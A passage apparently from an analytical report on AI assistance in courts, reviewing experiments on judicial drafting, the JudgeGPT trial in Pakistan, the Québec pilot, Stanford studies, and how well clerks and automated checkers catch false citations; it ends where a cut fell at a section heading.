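The best direct evidence that a convenient text can change what judges write concerns Wikipedia, not AI. In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in Ireland, where fewer than ten court cases had Wikipedia articles at the time. Law students and faculty wrote articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers paired decisions from the same year and area of law with similar citation histories, then posted one randomly chosen article from each pair and kept the other 77 private. Because the selection was random, a later difference in citations between the two groups should be due to the articles.

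The researchers posted most of the articles in May 2020 and counted citations until the end of that year. An article added about 0.12 citations a month to a case, an increase of 23% over the earlier average of 0.52. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so this overall result is fairly weak.

The effect was much clearer in the High Court, which holds trials in serious cases. There, an article added 0.129 citations a month to an average of 0.193, an increase of 66%, or about one extra citation per case every eight months. Chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers found no effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. Workload may be one reason for the difference, because the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts.

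To see whether judges also borrowed wording, the researchers compared the vocabulary of later judgments with that of both the posted and the private articles. Judgments resembled the posted articles slightly more, even after the researchers removed quotations from the cases themselves. Depending on the method, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between 3.5% and 13.7% of the time, so the evidence for borrowed language is weaker than the evidence for extra citations.

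It is harder to tell whether the articles changed any judge's reasoning. More than four-fifths of the extra High Court citations were neutral, meaning the judge mentioned the case as general legal background. Citations that supported the judge's conclusion also rose, but only by about 0.017 per case a month, or roughly one extra citation per case every five years. There was almost no change in citations where the judge explained why a case did not apply.

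Thompson and colleagues see this imbalance as a sign that judges or their staff were using Wikipedia to find support while writing. They argue that if only the lawyers had used it, both kinds of citation should have risen, because each side would have cited the newly prominent cases. The inference is uncertain because judges reject precedents by name so seldom that even a large percentage increase would be hard to detect, and because the researchers could not obtain the lawyers' briefs. They also did not measure whether any party won or lost because of an article.

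The Irish experiment shows that the easiest source to find can influence which cases a busy trial judge mentions, even in a profession that discourages relying on it. An AI draft would probably have more influence, because it comes with precedents already chosen and sentences ready to use. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment received a draft.

### Summaries, highlighting and 206 law students

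An AI summary might change how people read a case without changing the text they write. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested this in early 2022 with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly gave students a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the words that had most influenced the model's summary, both, or neither.

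Students with highlighting alone finished in just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% faster than the unaided group, which took just over 22. The summary by itself saved no time. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

The researchers also looked for signs that AI had affected the students' judgment. Students rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win and explained why. Neither form of assistance changed the ratings or the length and complexity of the explanations. Students with AI were as likely as the others to scroll to the end of a complaint. In a companion study of the same participants, students did not spend a larger share of their reading time on sections that were highlighted.

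The summaries gave students some reason to lean towards the plaintiff, because they repeated the accusations as facts. One began, "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race". The unchanged ratings are therefore mildly reassuring, but the experiment had only about 50 students per group and could have missed a modest shift. A one-sentence summary beside the full document is also a much weaker influence than a ten-page draft with a result and reasons.

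Nielsen and colleagues tested only good summaries, which two lawyers had rated fit to publish. Bad recommendations may have more effect, as a few did in the Los Angeles debt-case experiment. Students are also an imperfect substitute for judges. Nielsen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the two groups behaved differently, though the tasks in those studies involved deciding cases, not finding facts in a document.

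### When judges see a recommendation first

Researchers have studied judges who received a computer's advice before ruling, but the advice was usually a risk score, not a draft. A risk score is a statistical estimate of, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The formulas are much simpler than generative AI. Nielsen and colleagues summarise the results, which conflict:

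| Place | Decision | What happened when judges saw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | Release before trial | Little overall change in a randomised trial, according to preliminary results |
| Polk County, Iowa | Release before trial | More lenient decisions and more harsh ones, also in a randomised trial |
| Travis County, Texas | Release before trial | Less detention and more release without cash bail |
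| Virginia | Sentencing | Scores affected individual sentences, but judges departed from them more leniently for young defendants and less leniently for Black defendants, and overall imprisonment did not fall |

Some judges ignored the scores, some followed them, and those in Virginia seem to have combined them with their own preferences. In earlier work, Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the Virginia study, found that the effect of such scores faded over time, probably because judges returned to their old habits.

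An AI draft might influence a judge more than a risk score does. A judge can overrule a score with one word, but a judge who disagrees with a draft has to rewrite it or ask for another. Unlike a score, a draft also gives reasons, which the judge may find convincing. But those reasons give a careful judge more to disagree with. The risk-score studies cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Anchoring

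Anchoring is the tendency for a first answer to pull later answers towards it, even when people know the first one is a poor guide. Suppose two judges must decide how much the supervisor is owed, and only one has read a draft that proposes $20,000. If anchoring affects that judge, their figure will tend to be closer to $20,000 than the other judge's, even after they adjust the draft's figure.

Experiments have found anchoring in real judges. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion was obviously wrong, yet those judges awarded an average of about $882,000, compared with about $1,249,000 from the others. The judges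 were considering a hypothetical case at a conference, and the anchor came from a party, not from an AI system.

Anchoring on a number is easier to measure than anchoring on an argument. A judge may treat the case as a question about titles if the draft opens with the supervisor's job title, but as a question about hours if it opens with her time sheets. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel warns that if judges turn to AI before they have read the record and heard the arguments, AI can begin to shape their analysis and reinforce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. His ten-phase routine therefore starts without AI. This advice fits the experiments on numbers, but it is a judge's reasoned opinion about drafts and has not been tested.

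### Writing with an assistant that has a view

Other experiments have tested whether people adopt an opinion that an AI tool helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side as they typed. The suggestions influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

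In later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found that biased suggestions shown to people as they wrote shifted their attitudes more than similar points presented as ordinary text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift. The comparison with ordinary text is the most relevant result for courts, because it indicates that a judge who accepts suggestions sentence by sentence could be influenced more than one who reads a finished memo.

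The participants were members of the public who had no duty to be impartial and were given no evidence on the subjects they wrote about. A judge has opposing briefs, a record and often years of experience with the same legal question. Commercial tools would also seldom be deliberately biased, though the wording of a prompt can introduce a bias, as Rodriguez's did. It is not yet known whether AI drafts move judges' views in the same way.

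### Many courts and a few models

A clerk's habits affect one chambers, usually for a year or two, but a popular drafting tool, such as Learned Hand's, could affect hundreds of judges at once. Judges who ask it similar questions may receive the same leading case, the same order of issues and much the same phrasing.

There is some evidence that shared help makes writing more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who could use AI-generated ideas produced short stories that readers rated more highly but that resembled one another more. Carlson and colleagues suspected that clerks had a similar effect on the Supreme Court's opinions. Thompson and colleagues, who ran the Irish experiment, also worried that lawyers and judges who use Wikipedia to find cases could overlook precedents that nobody has summarised there.

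Some uniformity would be welcome, because people with similar cases should get similar rulings. Niall noted that AI sentencing recommendations would favour consistency. The products also run on several companies' models, and judges can edit the drafts, so courts would not all sound the same. Measuring the effect would require comparing courts' rulings before and after they adopted the same tool.

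Uniform reasoning is more worrying than uniform prose. When American appeals courts disagree about a statute, each has to answer the others' arguments, and the Supreme Court can choose between positions that several judges have worked out. If one model leads them all to the same reading, a mistake may spread without anyone having to defend it. Lawyers' use of the same models adds to the risk. In the overtime suit, both sides' lawyers and the judge's clerk might each ask a similar tool what the case is about. If the tools all miss an exception in the statute, it may never appear in the briefs or the draft, leaving the judge no competing argument to test the draft against.

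## Do judges work faster or better with AI assistance?

Courts adopt AI drafts mainly to get through their caseloads. Most of what judges have reported about saving time is their own impression, which is hard to check without a control group of similar people doing the same work without the tool. Researchers have run one very large trial with judges, in Pakistan, and a few smaller studies in Canada and the United States. Some found a substantial gain and one found none.

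### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial judges have little help with research or drafting. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built a chatbot for these judges, JudgeGPT, with the country's Federal Judicial Academy (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). In 118 district courts, they randomly assigned 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, to three groups. The volunteers each decided more than 100 cases a month on average, and only about a quarter were familiar with language models such as ChatGPT.

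JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searched about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword and gave the model the ten best-matching passages. The answers had footnotes that linked to those passages. The model had hidden instructions to cite only the cases it had received.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in a judge's work | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 |
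| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

Each course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments and a final project. In the tailored course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered legal search tools, machine learning and bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT. The control judges also took an official course with the same instructors, so attention from the instructors alone could not explain a difference between the groups. The tailored group was by far the largest because demand was high and the Academy asked for a larger group.

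### What the 6.3% figure measures

The trial's main result, a 6.3% increase in the number of cases resolved, does not come from comparing judges with JudgeGPT and tailored training to judges without them. The researchers could not make that comparison because Pakistan publishes case totals for districts, not for individual judges, and the latest totals were for 2024, before the generic and control groups had started.

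Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of their judges who were among the 487 trained in March 2024. They tested whether districts with larger shares resolved more cases in 2024 than in 2021 to 2023, after allowing for the national trend. For the median district, where about 20% of judges had the early training, the estimate is 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

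The volunteers who trained first were chosen at random, but a district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered, which was not random. The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, and the increase remained when they left out one region at a time. An estimate based on the number of trained judges instead of their share also showed an increase, but a less certain one.

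The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases than before. Judges with tailored training sent JudgeGPT only about 200 prompts in their first 40 weeks, or five a week. Drafting a few orders with it might save hours, but a gain of nearly a third is very large for such light use.

Other changes in the courts could have inflated the estimate. Pakistan's district courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024, a rise of 50%. The method subtracts the average rise, but if closures rose more steeply for other reasons in districts with many trained judges, the estimate would wrongly include the difference as an effect of JudgeGPT. The paper's summary statistics also list values as high as 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, which can't exceed 1.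 This may be a labelling mistake, but if those values went into the calculation, the 6.3% estimate would be unreliable.

### How the researchers measured quality

Judges can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked first at appeals, on the theory that losing parties would challenge hasty rulings more often. Districts where more judges were trained had less than 1% fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures cover only appeals within the district courts and don't include how many succeeded. Reversals by higher courts may take years to appear.

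They also collected about 4,000 opinions that the judges had written before and after the courses and submitted for them. A GPT model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge and picked the better one based on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. To check the model, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 of the same pairs without knowing which opinion came first. The lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 71%. The model was therefore about as reliable as a second lawyer, though random choices would have produced 50% agreement.

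In the tailored group, the later opinion won about 59% of the comparisons, against 42% in the control group. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study covered only 259 judges and one of the paper's two statistical tests does not rule out chance. Judges may also have handed in their best work, and a language model may favour prose that another model helped to write. A detection program did classify more of the tailored group's text as AI-generated, about eight percentage points above the control group's 15%.

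The length and readability of the opinions did not change significantly, nor did the number of statutes and precedents they cited. Nobody checked whether those authorities supported the rulings. An opinion could contain an unsupported citation, or a finding that contradicted the evidence, without affecting any of these measures, as long as the losing party did not appeal.

### What JudgeGPT achieved with generic training

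The judges with generic training had the same tool but hardly used it. After 40 weeks they had each logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts, while judges with tailored training had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200. Support for using such tools in court was already high and rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale in both groups. But judges in the generic group were not significantly more likely than control judges to describe themselves as frequent users of AI.

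The trial provides no estimate of how many extra cases the generic group resolved, because the court statistics end before that group started. The group's results on writing quality are too imprecise to interpret. The trial therefore shows convincingly that tailored training made judges use the tool more, but not that it made them resolve more cases.

Tailored training also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions. The course had warned that such questions were especially prone to invented answers. In about a fifth of all prompts, judges still handed over a substantial part of their job, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little guidance. One judge asked whether an accused man was entitled to bail in a smuggling case.

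The number of people who logged in each month also fell, from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 with accounts. The judges may have moved to newer chatbots or lost interest, but JudgeGPT's records cannot show which.

### Would better-staffed courts gain as much?

A Pakistani trial judge may have nobody else to tidy a draft or explain a procedural rule, whereas a US federal judge has law clerks who do this. In federal chambers, the same AI tool would mostly save the clerks' time and might barely change the number of cases resolved. Mehmood and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to richer countries. American judges without law clerks, who have heavy dockets and often limited technology, are probably the most similar to the judges in the study.

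An ordinary rollout might achieve less than the trial did. The judges were volunteers, and the researchers who measured the effects had also built the tool, with one of them teaching the courses. On the other hand, the GPT-4 models behind JudgeGPT are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so a newer tool might achieve more. JudgeGPT cost $2.73 a month for each account, not counting the labour to build and support it. Even an effect much smaller than 6.3% could repay that amount.

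### Nine restricted tools in Québec

The Superior Court of Québec, which had set aside Michel Jeanniot's arbitration award, later tested AI with its own judges under much tighter limits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) covers 98 days, from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026. From 42 volunteers, the court chose 22 judges, about 11% of its bench, at random within groups based on subject, district and comfort with technology.

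Each of the nine tools did one job inside Microsoft Teams. One revised writing, one translated between French and English, one corrected citation formatting and one answered questions about computer problems. Four others found articles in the Civil Code, the Code of Civil Procedure, the Criminal Code and the bankruptcy statute and reproduced them word for word. The last did the same with the judges' internal guide to family law.

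The court configured the tools to refuse requests to help decide a case, draft a judgment, interpret the law or summarise a long text. Judges could not enter confidential material from current cases. The pilot therefore tested help with language and with finding statutes, not delegated drafting.

The judges opened 893 sessions, or about three per judge each week. More than half were with the writing assistant, and only 11 were with the bankruptcy tool. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% agreed that the tools had helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, and 89% said they would be comfortable continuing to use such tools within a clear framework. Fewer than half found the tools useful for preparatory and repetitive work. Of the 17 who answered a survey after two months, 76% reported moderate or significant time savings, but 65% said their workload had stayed the same.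 Nobody timed the judges, so it is unclear which answer was more accurate.

The Superior Court of Québec had planned a control group but dropped it, because weekly meetings and individual support for participants left no capacity to run one. Instead, it varied when judges had access to the tools. Among the judges who answered the final survey, seven had the tools throughout, six lost them early and six got them late. All seven with uninterrupted access called the experience positive, but only one of the six who lost access did. The court concludes that continuous access matters more than when access begins. The groups are too small to support that general claim, and judges may have disliked losing the tools. Only two of the six who lost access noticed a gap in their work afterwards, which suggests that the tools had not yet saved most of them much effort.

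Court staff also wrote ten test questions for each tool and graded the answers themselves. Average scores ranged from 7.0 out of 10 for the family-law guide to 9.8 for the translator. The statute tools reproduced the expected article every time, but their answers were often incomplete. The criminal-law tool's scores ranged from 3 to 9. The citation tool invented the first name of a journal article's author.

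The court documented fewer than ten invented answers during the pilot. Others may have gone unnoticed, but the design probably helped, because a tool that copies out an article has little opportunity to invent one. To keep the tools reliable, the court had to retest all of them when Microsoft updated the underlying model, which delayed the launch by several weeks. Québec's courts later issued joint guidelines on AI. The pilot did not establish whether the tools had made any judge faster.

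### Law students and debt cases

Two experiments from Stanford did have control groups, although neither involved judges. One is the Los Angeles experiment in which law students reviewed uncontested debt cases. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, is another version of the paper described earlier and gives the results for each legal requirement. Students with the AI assistant got 4.9 percentage points more of the requirements right, a relative gain of 5.6%, and spent 12.6 seconds (25.9%) less on each one.

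The average conceals large differences between requirements:

| What the student had to check | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% |
| Whether the company asked for more than it had first claimed | 90% | 90% |

Case files averaged about 55 pages. For the first two requirements, the student had to search several pages for a date or an amount and compare it with the company's claim. For the third, the student compared two documents in known places, so the assistant could save less searching. Students still checked the third requirement faster with AI, but not more accurately.

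The assistant's design made its answers quick to check. The model first picked out quotations that seemed relevant. Software then searched the original file for each one and discarded any it couldn't find, and the model wrote a recommendation from the remaining quotations. A student who doubted the answer could open the quoted page in the file.

On the timing requirement, the assistant alone was right 86% of the time, less often than the students who used it, so the students must have corrected some of its mistakes. But with the assistant, students caught fewer of the cases where the company had failed to prove the debtor's address, 67% compared with 75% without it, a difference of only two cases.

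The court's own staff, who have much less time per case, might gain more from the assistant than the students did. In a random sample of 100 requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to bar a judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. But staff in a hurry might also accept more of the assistant's mistakes, especially after months of seeing it get most answers right. A year-long study that Worledge and colleagues are planning at the court could show which effect is stronger.

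### Officials who liked a tool that did not help

The other Stanford experiment concerned adjudicators, the officials who decide claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state agency on an AI aid for fact-finding. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them further questions. The aid read the claim, suggested topics to pursue and drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit.

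Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims. They alternated between weeks with the aid and weeks without it, so the researchers could compare each person's work under both conditions. Quality reviewers at the agency then chose the better questionnaire from each pair completed for the same claim, without knowing whether AI was used.

All eight adjudicators called the aid useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the questionnaires written with it. For easy claims, the aid helped adjudicators quickly confirm that little remained to be done. For complicated ones, they used the time saved on writing to edit the draft. The adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions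 to the AI's drafts.

Without the weeks in which adjudicators worked unaided, Magesh and colleagues could have credited the AI with an improvement that people achieved without it. Reviewers preferred questionnaires written by the AI alone to the agency's originals by 54% to 31%, with the rest ties. They also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching. The Québec pilot had no comparison with unaided work, so its judges could have wrongly credited the AI when they reported greater efficiency.

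The two adjudicators who said that the aid often suggested topics they would have missed did produce much better questionnaires with it. Their unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues'. This is a reason to try the aid with new staff, but the researchers formed this group after the trial, based on the adjudicators' own answers, and two people are too few to be sure.

### Recommendations about risk

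The assistance in these studies consisted of text or answers about documents, but judges in a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, published in *PNAS*, received algorithmic risk recommendations. These recommendations don't save the judge any reading or writing, so they can help only by improving the decision itself. Early results of the Wisconsin risk-score trial showed little overall change in release decisions.

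It is also harder to tell whether decisions of this kind are better. The Stanford researchers could mark each answer right or wrong because a debt file either proves the date of the last payment or doesn't. But when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back to court if released.

### Satisfaction and measured gains

Users' opinions were a poor guide to what the tools achieved:

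| Trial | What users reported | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, generic training | Support for AI rose as much as with tailored training | Less than a quarter as many prompts |
| Québec | 84% did certain tasks more efficiently | No timings and no control group |
| Colorado | All eight found the aid useful | No gain in speed or average quality |
| Los Angeles | No significant rise in confidence | Faster and more accurate |

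One reason may be that people notice a draft appearing more than the time they spend correcting it. But half of the Colorado adjudicators doubted that the aid saved them time, so a court that surveys its judges would learn more by asking about time than about usefulness. It would learn even more by timing some judges with the tool and others without it.

### Why the results differ

The task is probably the most important difference between the two Stanford experiments. In the Los Angeles debt cases, the answer took a long time to find and a few seconds to check. In Colorado, the AI wrote questions almost instantly, but the adjudicator still had to compare them with the claim and decide what was missing. Judges do both kinds of work. Finding every passage in which a witness discussed curbside voting, as Rodriguez did with Merlin, resembles the debt cases, while reviewing a ten-page draft opinion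 is more like the Colorado task. Judges may therefore save more time with AI that searches a trial record than with AI that writes the ruling, unless they sign the draft with little editing.

The Pakistani result does not fit this pattern neatly. Judges there used JudgeGPT mainly for legal questions and writing, but the estimated gain was large. Staffing may explain some of the difference. The Colorado adjudicators had time to think and did good work unaided, so the tool had little room to improve it. A judge with 100 rulings to issue this month may accept a competent draft that an adjudicator without a backlog would have rewritten. Part of the extra speed could come from lighter checking, which might not show up in appeal rates.

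Only the Pakistani study varied the training, and it could reliably measure only use of the tool. More use is valuable if judges use the tool for something it does well, so the shift away from open-ended legal questions may matter more than the number of prompts. The Québec judges had weekly meetings throughout the pilot, and nobody knows how they would have fared without them.

JudgeGPT and the Los Angeles assistant both linked their answers to source documents. Worledge and colleagues chose exact quotations because earlier experiments had found that explaining how a model reached its answer could make people accept more of its wrong recommendations. With a quotation, readers can check the answer themselves. This is a good argument, but none of these trials compared the same tool with and without links, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the links.

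## Which checks catch errors before a decision issues?

Even when a draft saves time, someone has to find its mistakes before the judge signs. Researchers have tested automated citation checkers on legal text, and studies of nurses offer indirect evidence about second readers. For the other checks that courts use or have considered, there is almost no evidence beyond a few cases in which the check failed.

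### How much a second check adds

Suppose a draft opinion has 30 citations and each has a 2% chance of being false. That rate is an assumption, but it falls within the range that Liu and colleagues measured for newer versions of ChatGPT. According to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*, a spokesperson for Perplexity, the tool behind the first Mississippi order, gave a similar figure of 1.84% for its answers on all subjects on the day in question.

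Each citation is sound 98% of the time, so the chance that all 30 are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 55%. That leaves about a 45% chance of at least one false citation. Checking changes the odds as follows:

| Checks on the draft | Chance that a given citation is still false | Chance of at least one false citation in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 45% |
| One clerk, who catches 90% of errors | 0.2% | 6% |
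| Two clerks working independently | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Two clerks relying on the same AI summaries | 0.16% | 5% |

If a second clerk catches 90% of errors and is just as likely to catch those the first clerk missed, the two checks are independent and the second cuts the remaining risk tenfold. The benefit can be much smaller if both clerks read the same AI summary of each cited case instead of the case itself. If the summary wrongly reports that a case supports the draft, both will approve the citation. If bad summaries caused eight in ten of the first clerk's misses, the second clerk can catch at most the other two, and the risk falls by only about a fifth.

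A second AI product can miss the first one's errors because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. When the researchers used one model to grade another, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake.

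Repeating a check with one model adds even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model forecasting together were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Neither experiment involved citations, but a clerk who asks a chatbot to confirm the cases it cited is probably getting much less than an independent check.

### Looking a case up and reading it

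Checking that a case exists is quick because the answer is yes or no. A clerk types the volume and page into a database and compares the name and year, which takes about a minute. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, concludes that database lookups largely solve the problem of fake cases.

Checking that a case supports a point takes longer because the clerk has to read the case. Suppose the draft in the overtime suit states that a supervisor who mostly packs boxes is not a manager, and cites a real decision about a warehouse. That court treated packing as one factor among several and ruled for the worker mainly because she could not hire or fire anyone. The name, page and subject are correct, but the draft states the rule too broadly. To notice this, the clerk must find the passage and follow the reasoning. The clerk must also check that no later court has overruled the decision.

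A false quotation is easier to find than a false summary because software can search the cited opinion for the exact words. A simple search can miss an accurate quotation that has brackets or omissions, but a clerk can quickly check those.

The table lists what a checker needs to find each kind of error and the share of those errors that GPT-5 caught when Liu and colleagues let it search a legal database and the web.

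| Error | What the checker must open | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, or a real citation under the wrong name | A database's index | More than 80% |
| Quotation altered by a word or two | The text of the opinion | 95% |
| Wrong account of what the court held | The opinion, read with care | 83% |
| Wrong page number | A copy with the official page numbers | 53% |
| False fact about the record | The complaint, exhibits and transcripts | Not tested |
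| Omitted argument | Both sides' briefs | Not tested |

### Automated citation checkers

GPT-5 caught most of the errors in one test but also raised many false alarms. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case summaries written by AI models. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors in the test portion, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but caught only 63% of the errors. A larger share of the alarms would be false in an ordinary draft, where far fewer passages contain a mistake.

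Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database that the models searched, which had no entry for 132 of the correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors, while GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere, flagged 25%. GPT-5 searched so thoroughly that it used up its allowance of 30 steps on almost a third of the excerpts, even though a typical excerpt contained only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

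Verma gave 14 versions of commercial models a passage from a court opinion or a brief, together with the text of the cited page, so they did not have to search for it. He asked whether the page supported the passage. When he swapped the case for an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he kept the right case and changed only the page, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

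In one example, the passage quoted a rule of securities law about reading statements in context, but Verma pointed the citation to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a sentence supposedly from that page. About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses included a similar assurance that the page "expressly states" the point. A clerk who trusts these explanations would be worse off than one given only a yes or no, because the explanation removes the reason to check the page.

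A wrong page number is often harmless, since the support may be a few pages away, but Verma's test is useful because it shows whether a model compares the claim with the page or only recognises the subject. His figures may slightly understate the models' performance, because some of the altered pages may support the passage by chance. Three legal analysts who reviewed samples agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time.

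Telling the models to look for the exact words improved every model's results on citations to the wrong page, but it also increased false alarms. Even under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning wrongly flagged 13% of the sound citations in court opinions. At that rate, a clerk checking a draft with 30 citations would look into about four good ones, although the draft would contain on average fewer than one false one. That may still be worthwhile, because four cases are quicker to read than 30, but the clerk can't treat the other 26 as safe. Both papers tested models older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. The newer models may do better, but in Verma's test larger and newer models were not always more reliable.

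Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest that courts run automatic citation checks when a filing arrives. This would help chambers most with invented cases, which software finds reliably and could flag before a clerk or a drafting tool copies them from a brief into a ruling.

### A second clerk and printed cases

After the Mississippi order, Wingate adopted two new checks. A second law clerk must independently review every draft before he sees it, and his staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

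The printing rule should stop invented cases, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. It would have exposed *Cousins*, the fake decision in Wingate's replacement order. Printing takes a few minutes per case and puts the opinions in front of the judge. But it does not prove that anyone has read them, and it would not have revealed the false parties and sworn statements in the first order. Wingate did not specify whether the second clerk should also compare the draft with the complaint and the exhibits.

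No study appears to have measured how many errors a second law clerk catches. The closest research is on hospitals, which often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration* (2020) found that nurses almost always followed this rule but rarely checked independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had already told the second what to expect. Primed checks took about six minutes each and did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single nurse's check.

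*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised simulation, found that independent checks improved error detection for experienced nurses but not for nurses early in their careers. The checks added about five minutes for each set of medicines. The researchers also warned of social loafing, which means making less effort when someone else shares the responsibility. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses were more likely to neglect the second check when busy, when no colleague was free or when the risk seemed low.

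Checking a legal citation takes much longer than checking a dose of medicine, because the reviewer has to read an opinion instead of a label. Still, most law clerks are recent graduates, and the two clerks in a chambers may be friends who trust each other's work. A drafter who highlights the supporting passage in each printout primes the reviewer to read the case the same way. The reviewer would learn more by reading a clean copy and deciding what the case stands for before looking at the draft. That takes more time, and a judge with one clerk or none can't do it.

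### Several reviews, a ban and a lock on the docket

Neals (2025) relies on several levels of review and a written ban on generative AI in research and drafting. Several levels of review could in principle catch any of these errors, because one reader can check citations while another checks facts, but each level adds reading time and delays the ruling. Nobody knows how well the reviews in his chambers work, because by his account the faulty draft skipped them. He wrote that he had since strengthened his review policy but gave no details.

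A ban on AI tools can prevent some errors but cannot detect any. It does nothing about a clerk's misreading or a fake case copied from a lawyer's brief, and it gives up whatever time the tools would have saved. The only evidence on bans from these two cases is that Neals's oral ban did not stop his intern from using ChatGPT. A written ban removes the excuse of not having heard it, but the judge still depends on staff to obey. It is also hard to define what a ban covers. Neals noted that common research tools, and his citation checker, now contain AI that users cannot avoid.

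Allison Goddard, the California magistrate judge, told Bloomberg Law that students who learned to write with generative AI may arrive in chambers thinking it is fine to use. She has written guidelines for using AI instead of banning it. No study has compared errors in chambers that ban AI with errors in chambers that allow it under rules.

Since both judges blamed the release of an early draft, the most direct remedy would be a lock on the docket, with the filing system refusing an order until a named person had recorded that the checks were complete. The lock would stop staff from skipping checks, though it would not find errors itself. It would add a few seconds per order and perhaps a worrying delay in an emergency. Wingate's restraining order was dated Sunday, 20 July 2025, when a chambers might have few people available to sign off. The lock would also fail if staff confirmed the checks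 from habit without doing them. Neither judge reported adopting one, and there is no evidence on how well it works.

The value of a lock depends on how often unreviewed drafts are released. Bruce Green, who directs Fordham University's law and ethics centre, asked whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that two drafts released by accident both misused AI, according to the story in the AI Incident Database. If such releases are common, a lock would prevent many errors that now go unnoticed. If they are rare, the fact that both drafts misused AI gives some reason to doubt that skipped review was the whole problem.

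### Links and copies of authorities

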